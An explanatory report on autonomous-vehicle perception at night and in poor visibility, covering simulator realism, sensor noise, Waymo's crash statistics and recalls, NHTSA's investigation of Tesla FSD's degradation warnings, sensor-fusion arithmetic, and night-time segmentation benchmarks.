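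Part of the difference may come from the scenes, because the real and simulated fog data contained different streets and cars. The 1,604 real fog frames also come from only about 24 sequences. The simulations used added effects rather than a generative model, so the results do not show how Waymo's simulator would perform.

Pais, Faccio and Clausen (2026) report a more encouraging result for night in *Making the Discrete Continuous*. They made low-light versions of camera images, with noise that matched the sensor's, and found that a person detector performed similarly on these and on real low-light images. Developers can therefore test at many light levels, which matters because the cars in the IIHS tests behaved unpredictably from one level to the next. Adapting a real image is easier than generating a whole night scene, since the people and the street are already in the image.

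Other studies provide weaker checks. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers 9,726 simulated scenarios in its main experiment but only a limited set of tests with a real vehicle. Those tests confirmed that perception got worse as expected, but not that it got worse by the same amount as in simulation. For artificial rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both the rain itself and whether perception deteriorates as it does in real rain, rather than relying on the equipment's rainfall setting alone.

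A simulator's errors also limit how low a failure rate a developer can demonstrate with it. Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in a million simulated encounters but would miss 1% of the same people in reality. More simulation would never reveal this. To show directly that such disagreements occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, the developer would need to match about 30,000 real encounters with simulated ones and find no disagreements. Testing the detector itself would take as many real encounters. The developer might also need to repeat the comparison after a major change to the detector, because the new version could respond to different flaws in the simulated images.

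This is less of a problem when the purpose is to find failures. If the system misses a pedestrian in a generated scene, the developer can stage a similar scene on a test track to check whether the failure is real. Waymo's billions of simulated miles may be very useful for this, even if they cannot establish a collision rate.

### Whether generated nights contain real sensor noise

In the dark, a camera receives so little light that random variation in the number of photons becomes visible as grain. The sensor also adds its own noise, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists heat, interference and the rounding of measurements to digital values among the causes. This noise can hide a person in dark clothing. If a generative model produces a picture of a dark street without the noise, the detector may find someone it would miss in reality.

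This problem is likely because fine grain is difficult to predict and compress, so a model that works on compressed video may lose it. NVIDIA also removed training clips with some visual defects, uses a fast decoder that reduces image quality, and sends frames to the driving software as JPEG files, which can blur fine detail further. *Noise Synthesis for Low-Light Image Denoising with Diffusion Models* (2025) found that conventional diffusion models could not adequately reproduce low-light noise, and OmniDreams is a model of this type.

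Generated scenes can look convincing and still have this problem. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), AI judges accepted 95.8% of the night images from the two best generators. They accepted only 17.6% from another generator, apparently because its images were so dark that the scene was hard to make out. But real unlit roads can be that dark too, so selecting images this way could remove the hardest night scenes from a test.

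*A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging* (2026) shows how much simulating a sensor's noise can improve a model trained on simulated images. The sensor in the study counts single photons. Simulating its noise, as well as the random arrival of photons, raised the model's accuracy on real images by 11 percentage points at the brightest of three light levels and by 56 points at the darkest. Most of the gain came from simulating dark counts, which are signals the sensor produces when no photon has arrived. Driving cameras use a different kind of sensor, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

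The main reply to the objection is that developers can measure a sensor's noise and add it to simulated images, and the same study supports this. With the study's full noise model, accuracy on real images reached 93.75% at 0.15 lux, darker than the federal braking test requires. *VisionSIM* (2026) fits a simulator's settings to measurements from a particular device, including its typical noise and failures. Diffusion models can also improve. The 2025 study that found them inadequate produced realistic results after three changes, including treating light-dependent noise separately from other noise.

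Adding noise to a generated driving video is harder than adding it to a simulated sensor reading, because the amount of noise depends on how much light reached each part of the sensor, and a finished video shows brightness only after the camera has adjusted and compressed the image. Pais and colleagues avoided this problem by using raw images, which record the sensor's output before that processing. The developer of a generative simulator could also avoid it by training the simulator on raw recordings, or by estimating the original light levels from the finished video, if that could be done reliably.

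Lidar partly resolves the objection, since darkness does not weaken its echoes and Waymo's simulator generates both camera and lidar data. But the generated lidar points must also be accurate. If a dashcam video is too dark to show a person at the roadside, the lidar points generated from it will probably omit that person, whom a real lidar would detect. Waymo could measure this error with its own night recordings, by generating lidar points from the camera video alone and comparing them with the points its cars recorded.

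## Waymo's crash record: what driverless miles can show about night driving

Waymo's taxis have driven far enough without a human driver that their rate of injury crashes can now be measured directly, which is not possible with Waymo's simulator. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with a benchmark, the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault.

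### The latest comparison

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as independent and the benchmark as exact. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, but three is so far below 58 that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

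The reduction varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from 404 to 15, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. In most of these rear-end crashes, another driver probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

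The IIHS study is also the best independent check on the overall result, although its mileage data came from Waymo. Robotaxi companies had to report even a scrape, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%).

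### Objections and replies

Nearly half of the Waymos in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared several robotaxi companies' crashes with human drivers' crashes and found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The 82% reduction in crashes that deployed an airbag supports this reply. Occupancy matters little in pedestrian crashes, because an empty taxi can injure a pedestrian as badly as a full one.

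The benchmark is also open to objection because Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for unreported crashes. It uses NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower instead of 82%.

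Teoh and colleagues also point out that average human driving includes drunk, distracted and aggressive driving, so a lower crash rate does not by itself show that a robotaxi is safe. Waymo answers that the comparison measures how its cars affect current road safety, and that it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough. To calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need their mileage, which is hard to estimate.

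IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal reporting system more than it criticises Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

### Matching the benchmark by place and hour

Dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison fair if the two groups drive in different conditions, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, a paper by Waymo employees, describe a way to correct for this. They divide driving into slices, such as map cells of about 1.27 square kilometres or blocks of hours, and calculate the human crash rate λₛ in each slice s. They then average these rates, weighting each by the miles mₛ that the robotaxis drove there:

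benchmark = Σ mₛλₛ / Σ mₛ

The resulting benchmark is the crash rate human drivers would have had if they had driven where and when the robotaxis did. In San Francisco, matching by place raised the benchmark by between 10% and 47%, depending on crash severity. Matching by time of day changed it by between −2% and +16%.

Waymo's data page matches by place but not by hour, because the public traffic data it uses are annual averages. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), human drivers cover only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 am, while Waymo's share is about four times as large, or roughly 6%. Suppose that the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average, which is within the range Waymo found. If the average is 1, the human rate for the rest of the day is 0.954, and the matched benchmark is

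0.06 × 4 + 0.94 × 0.954 ≈ 1.14

A robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers at every hour would therefore look 14% worse than the unmatched benchmark, so the missing adjustment makes Waymo look worse.

A comparison with a matched benchmark can still hide a problem at night. Suppose a fleet crashes twice as often as human drivers between midnight and 4 am but half as often during the rest of the day. Its overall rate would be 0.06 × 8 + 0.94 × 0.477, or about 0.93, which is 18% below the matched benchmark. The problem would be visible only in separate results for the night hours.

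### Separate results for night

In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic data to build a human benchmark, which they compared with Waymo's record over 127 million miles. Matching by place, hour and day raised the benchmark to between 1.41 and 1.71 times the overall average. Waymo's rate was lower than the matched benchmark by 82% for injury crashes (95% interval 77–88%) and 90% for serious or fatal ones (78–100%). The data page, which doesn't match by hour, gives the same injury figure, so leaving out the hour seems to have made little difference to the main result.

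Waymo had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers at every time of day studied. For serious injuries, the difference was significant in only some periods, including midnight to 4 am. Waymo estimates that it avoided 359 injury crashes over the 127 million miles, 189 of them between 8 pm and 4 am.

This is good evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers at night, but weaker evidence that their perception works well in the dark. Human drivers crash more at night partly because more of them are drunk or tired. If darkness doubled a robotaxi's crash rate while the human rate quadrupled, a robotaxi crash rate 82% below the human rate by day would be 91% below it at night. Comparing Waymo's own night and day crash rates on the same streets would give better evidence about its perception.

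The periods are also defined by clock time, and 8 pm in San Francisco is light in June but dark in December. Teoh and colleagues did record lighting, and found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. They had no mileage by lighting condition, so the higher share may simply reflect more night driving.

Dusk may need separate attention. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles by their circumstances and found that automated vehicles crashed 5.25 times as often as human-driven ones at dawn and dusk. The study was not limited to Waymo, so the figure may not apply to Waymo's current taxis. The IIHS data cannot show whether it does, because they group dawn and dusk with daylight.

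### RAND's calculation, ten years later

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

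Waymo's 271.3 million miles have almost reached the first figure, but they include at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit him, according to *Data* (2026), an Arizona newspaper article. It was the only death in NHTSA's data on Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths before 2025, but neither count covers January to May 2025.

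The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. In the areas IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles outside freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles if it has been involved in one fatal crash, below the human rate, but 2.3 if it has been involved in two, slightly above it. So the conclusion could depend on a single crash that Waymo did nothing to cause. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate result on deaths.

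As with Aurora's trucks, it takes far fewer miles to show a difference in less severe outcomes than in deaths. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the required distance also falls when the difference between the two rates being compared is larger.

### What remains when only night miles count

Suppose that 6% of Waymo's miles fall between midnight and 4 am, that 3% of those are in rain, and that its crash rates are the same in all conditions. The table gives the most likely number of crashes and the resulting 95% interval for the rate per million miles.

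| Miles counted | Million miles | Injury crashes | Interval | Pedestrian injury crashes | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 271.3 | 183 | 0.58–0.78 | 7 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Midnight to 4 am | 16.3 | 11 | 0.34–1.21 | 0 | 0–0.23 |
| Midnight to 4 am, in rain | 0.49 | 0 | 0–7.6 | 0 | 0–7.6 |

Only about a seventeenth of the miles were driven between midnight and 4 am, so the interval for injury crashes in those hours is about four times as wide. It is still narrow enough to compare with human drivers, whose rate is much higher in those hours. In rain, however, even a record with no crashes would be consistent with an injury rate 11 times Waymo's overall rate and with a pedestrian injury rate more than 20 times the human average.

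Waymo would have to drive about 150 billion miles in total to measure its crash rate on rainy nights as precisely as its overall crash rate, so it needs targeted tests for such conditions.

### New cities and new software

Early results from a new city can mislead in either direction. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on only two crashes. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in the city, Waymo had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

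Human drivers' crash risk also varies between cities. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. A reduction measured in Phoenix therefore does not give a crash rate for either city. It also provides no evidence about snow, since none of the areas in the comparison gets much of it.

Waymo also combines miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data for each release, and says it assesses new releases through its safety case. This is reasonable, but if a new release were worse at detecting pedestrians at night, the hundreds of millions of miles driven by earlier releases would hide the change at first.

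### Dangerous errors without injuries

A perception error can recur many times before it hurts anyone and appears in the injury figures. Waymo's recalls in 2026 illustrate this. On 20 April, an empty taxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software had recognised the hazard and slowed the car but did not stop it, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Either the system misjudged whether the water was passable, or its driving rules allowed it to continue anyway. Detecting water is easier than judging its depth, because the surface hides the road.

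Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it tightened weather restrictions and changed its maps, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. These changes narrowed the ODD but did not improve how the software assesses water. Waymo was still developing a final remedy in May.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents in which its taxis drove onto closed freeways, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). It had already restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. In November, it issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, after 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It did not yet have a final fix.

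Days before the November recall, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three of the taxis had driven into construction zones near Burlingame. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. An injury on a freeway would not have changed the 82% figure, because the comparison excludes freeways. Road crews often close lanes at night, so darkness may have contributed to some of these errors, but the recall concerns the lane closures.

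Releasing a software update does not prove that it fixed the problem. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its taxis had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights. *NHTSA opened a recall query* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo installed it. To show that its taxis now illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation. A large fleet could have that many encounters in ordinary service, but it would meet far fewer flooded roads than stopped school buses.

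## The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires an attentive driver, whereas Waymo's taxis have to handle perception errors on their own. In 2025, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, pointed out to Tesla that its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. If the cameras don't work well enough in low sun, fog or dust, the driver has to take over, and NHTSA is investigating whether FSD warns drivers in time.

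### From a fatal crash to an engineering analysis

Shortly after 5 pm on 27 November 2023, a 2021 Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November. KQED reported, citing police, that two vehicles had already collided and blocked the left lane. The victim, 71-year-old Johna Story, had stopped to help. Carscoops describes video from the Tesla in which direct sunlight on the horizon obscures the road ahead. Tesla settled a lawsuit over the crash in June 2026 (Chen, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026).

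NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in a notice with the same title (2026). This stage is normally the last before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
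| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its performance has degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. The new wording of the alleged problem narrows the inquiry. A driver-assistance system can be acceptable even if it cannot drive into a low sun, as long as it detects this and hands over to the driver early enough.

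### How degradation detection works

Tesla developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar. Such a system estimates from the camera images whether they still show enough of the road. Possible signs of degradation include large areas of pure white, low contrast and falling confidence in detected objects. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system can alert the driver, slow the car or disengage.

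This differs from out-of-distribution detection, which SMIRK's safety cage used to reject objects unlike those in its training data. A training set may contain thousands of images of low sun, so a washed-out image can resemble that data even when glare hides a person in the lane.

The warning also has to come early. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second), the driver needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, look at the road and brake, and the car then slows at 0.7 g. It stops in

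29 × 3 + 29² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 148 metres

The alert therefore has to come at least 5.1 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. If the software takes 2 seconds to recognise the glare, the glare has to begin about 206 metres before the obstacle. Because the glare hides the obstacle, the software has to warn the driver whenever the car could not stop within the distance the cameras reliably cover, even if the road turns out to be empty.

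This produces many warnings that seem pointless to the driver. Suppose visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that flags 95% of the poor minutes and 1% of the clear ones gives 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones. Nothing will happen after most of the correct warnings either, so drivers may learn to ignore the warnings.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. Without the chime, a driver who is not looking at the screen will probably miss the alert. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any safety studies behind it. It also asked how Tesla had reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether this had caused the system to miss more real hazards.

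On the same day, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This finding makes it harder to justify missing many hazards to avoid unnecessary braking.

### What NHTSA found

NHTSA found that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings where the warning was also missing or late. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

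Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its federal report on the Arizona crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not the other six. This does not mean that it would have prevented any of the three. Nine crashes are too few for a precise estimate, and if they were a random sample, the share that the update could affect might be anywhere from 7% to 70%. NHTSA's concern covers both the original system and the updated one, and in March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

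The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period.

The published figures do not give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, but not for how much of it was in glare, fog or dust. A few well-documented crashes are still enough to show that the system can fail to warn a driver, though not how often this happens.

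The findings provide little evidence about ordinary night driving. NHTSA's letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote gives darkness and general rain as examples of conditions that headlights and wipers may clear. The investigation might therefore exclude a crash in which FSD failed to detect a dark-clothed pedestrian in its headlight beam, though it could include one involving glare from oncoming headlights.

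### The "Radar Saves Us" document

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In the July letter, NHTSA requested the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only design in conditions like those of the nine crashes.

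The contents of the "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. In *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the news site Electrek says the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title. In the Romanian article *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, Playtech points out that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical scenario.

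Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about this document, in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, no public version of the answers had appeared, and there had been no recall.

Outsiders may never see most of the evidence. NHTSA withheld all of one 2025 response from Tesla, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the preliminary evaluation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In a separate case that the Washington Post brought, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and software versions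 are confidential but was not persuaded that releasing data on the ODD would cause harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

### The case for cameras alone

Roads are built for human eyes, and only cameras can read signs, traffic lights and the colour of lane markings, so developers need them. The argument for leaving out radar is that its readings will sometimes conflict with the camera's, and the software then needs a way to choose between them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that cameras had become so good that adding radar made the combined signal worse.

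Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a stopped vehicle is in the car's path during 100 out of every million seconds of driving. A radar detects it in 99 of those seconds, but it also reports an obstacle in one clear second out of 1,000, perhaps because of an echo from a bridge. That adds about 1,000 false reports. When the radar reports an obstacle, it is right only about 9% of the time:

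99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.09

If the software brakes on radar detections alone, it brakes wrongly ten times for every correct stop. But if it brakes only after the camera confirms the obstacle, the radar doesn't help when glare blinds the camera.

The result depends heavily on the radar's quality. With one false report in 100,000 clear seconds, about 91% of the radar's reports would be correct. This fits Musk's concession, in the same exchange, that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. He said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Electrek replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available, which weakens Musk's argument as it applies to new cars.

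Older radar did not solve the problem of stationary vehicles. In 2021, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, US regulators began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. Most Teslas on the road at that time still had radar.

### What a large fleet can supply

A camera-only design also helps a company build a large fleet of cars with similar, fairly cheap sensors, which will often encounter rare events. In one of the marketing posts that NHTSA asked about, Tesla wrote that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year. At this rate, the fleet would cover Waymo's total of 271.3 million driverless miles in under 32 hours, and would encounter a once-in-100-million-mile event about 750 times a year.

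Most of these miles probably have a human at the controls, which is useful for collecting data. If the driver brakes hard for something the software had not detected, the braking marks a failure that the software could not have found alone. Later images can also help, because a person who is invisible at 80 metres may be obvious at 30, and software can then go back and label the earlier images.

But Tesla's post does not justify its further conclusion that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, however rare. At an average of 30 mph, driving 75 billion miles a year would produce 2.5 billion hours of video from each camera position, so the company can keep only a small selection. Saving clips when the software detects something strange will miss scenes in which it detected nothing strange, and saving them when the driver brakes will miss scenes in which the sun dazzled the driver too.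 Tesla has also had difficulty identifying crashes consistently, which suggests that finding the right recordings can be harder than making them.

Low sun is not rare. Even if it affected only one mile in 1,000, the fleet would drive 75 million miles in it each year, so a shortage of recordings is unlikely to explain the missed warnings. Tesla may have labelled too few recordings or set its thresholds too high, or the images may have lacked the necessary information. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the thresholds, the numbers of missed and false detections, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data. Tesla's answers could help distinguish between these explanations.

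More training cannot restore information that is missing from the image. If a scene with a pedestrian and one without produce the same white patch, no model can tell them apart from that image. According to the NHTSA notice that closed the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare. The name probably means that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that the processing discards, but not light that never reached the sensor because fog or dust scattered it. Tesla also says that it has changed the cameras on older vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

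### What a second kind of sensor adds

The argument for using several types of sensor is that each type fails in different conditions. Suppose cars encounter 100,000 stopped vehicles, 1,000 of them in glare, and a camera misses 0.1% of those in clear light and 50% of those in glare. The table shows how many vehicles the system would miss if it braked whenever the camera or a second sensor detected one.

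| Sensors | Missed in clear light | Missed in glare | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 99 | 500 | 599 |
| Two cameras that miss the same vehicles in glare | under 1 | 500 | about 500 |
| Two cameras whose misses in glare are unrelated | under 1 | 250 | about 250 |
| One camera, and a radar that misses 10% in any light | 10 | 50 | about 60 |

The radar in this example is far more useful than a second camera because glare does not affect it, even though it has a miss rate of 10% and the camera's average is 0.6%. A developer who multiplied the two cameras' average miss rates would expect about 4 missed vehicles, but the true number is at least 250.

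A small correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit. If two sensors each have a miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing (p), the chance that both miss is one in 10,000 when the misses are independent, but about one in 900 when their correlation (ρ) is only 0.1. When ρ is 1, the chance is one in 100, and the second sensor adds nothing. In fog, ρ for a camera and a lidar may be closer to 1.

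The figures for radar also overstate how well it detects pedestrians, who reflect much less of its signal than cars do. A radar that missed half of them would leave about 300 misses in the example, no better than a second camera whose misses were unrelated to the first's. There is no public evidence that radar would have saved Story.

Radar could still improve degradation detection without controlling the brakes. If radar tracks a vehicle ahead that the cameras have lost, the cameras may have failed. FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in some of the crashes. A false radar report would then cause an unnecessary warning instead of an emergency stop, which avoids much of the harm, although too many warnings would again lead drivers to ignore them.

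### The driver as the second sensor

In a camera-only car, the attentive driver is the backup, but glare from a low sun impairs both the driver and the cameras. Suppose an alert driver misses 0.1% of the stopped vehicles in clear light and 20% in glare. The driver and camera together would miss about 2 of the 100,000 vehicles if their errors were unrelated, but they would miss about 100 because glare affects both.

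Drivers may also pay less attention as the system improves, because they rarely need to intervene. In her 2025 message, Topka warned that drivers might rely too much on FSD. The July letter lists public statements by Tesla and Musk that could add to this risk, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but according to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

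Tesla now also operates cars in which nobody can take over the driving. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency's inquiry into the Cybercab concerns its compliance with vehicle standards. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that a Tesla guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the car's operating conditions. A car that brakes by itself does not need the 3 seconds allowed for a human driver to react. If the software needs half a second, the stopping distance at 65 mph falls from 148 metres to about 76. But if the software fails to recognise that fog has blocked its cameras' view, a passenger who notices cannot use a brake pedal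 to stop the car.

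## Adapting daytime perception to night with few or no labelled night images

A night image often still contains a faint outline of a pedestrian that a better-trained network could recognise, whereas glare and fog can erase the pedestrian from the image. Developers have plenty of labelled daytime images but few labelled night ones, so researchers have tried to adapt daytime networks to night with as few night labels as possible. Much of their work concerns semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, sky or person. They typically start from Cityscapes, which has 2,975 labelled training images, nearly all from clear days, and test the result on two Swiss benchmarks, Dark Zurich and ACDC.

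### Matched images of the same places

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, describe how they built the Dark Zurich dataset. They drove the same laps of the city by day, at twilight and at night, and used GPS to pair each dark image with a daytime image of the same place. Most laps supplied unlabelled training images, including 2,416 taken at night. They labelled 201 night images from two other laps, 50 for validation (choosing a method's settings) and 151 for testing.

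Night images are hard to label because people cannot tell what the darkest parts show. About 70% of the 345 night images with pixel labels in BDD100K have severe labelling errors, such as sky labelled as building. For Dark Zurich, annotators first marked what they could recognise in the night image alone, then used a corresponding daytime image to label some of the remaining regions. About a quarter of the labelled pixels were unrecognisable without the daytime image.

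*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) applied a similar procedure to 4,006 images, divided about equally between night, fog, rain and snow. Of the 1,006 night images, 400 are for training, 106 for validation and 500 for testing, and the three sets come from different places. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average, or about 1,300 hours for 400 images.

A daytime image of the same place helps annotators label walls and kerbs, but it cannot show who was standing there at night. ACDC's annotators could also watch the night video, in which a person might step into the light. But if they still cannot make out a person in a dark doorway, they may label those pixels as building or leave them unlabelled. The benchmark then does not penalise a network for missing that person.

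### Mean intersection-over-union

Both benchmarks score each class by its intersection-over-union (IoU):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to the class, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN is the number of the class's pixels it assigns to other classes. Suppose a 1,000-pixel image contains three classes, and the network mistakes half of a person's pixels for road.

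| Class | True pixels | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 800 | 800 | 10 | 0 | 98.8% |
| Building | 180 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Person | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50% |

The network labels 99% of the pixels correctly, but the mean IoU is only 82.9% because each class has equal weight. The benchmarks add up the pixels from all test images before calculating each class's IoU, then average over 19 classes.

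### Training on the network's own predictions

One way to use unlabelled night images is to label them with a network trained on daytime images. Researchers then train the network on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if a person had drawn them. They either keep only the high-confidence predictions or make those count more in training, and they repeat the process with the improved network. In many versions, a second copy of the network makes the pseudo-labels. Its weights are a running average of the weights of the network being trained, so one bad training step has little effect on the labels.

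Training can reinforce a confident mistake, such as labelling a dark coat as road. Confidence was a poor guide when Sakaridis and colleagues tested the network DeepLabv3+ on ACDC's night images, using a score that gives credit for low confidence where human annotators were unsure. The network scored 59.2 when they treated it as fully confident everywhere and 59.1 when they used its own confidence. It scored 67.1 when they replaced its confidence with the annotators' record of the unrecognisable regions.

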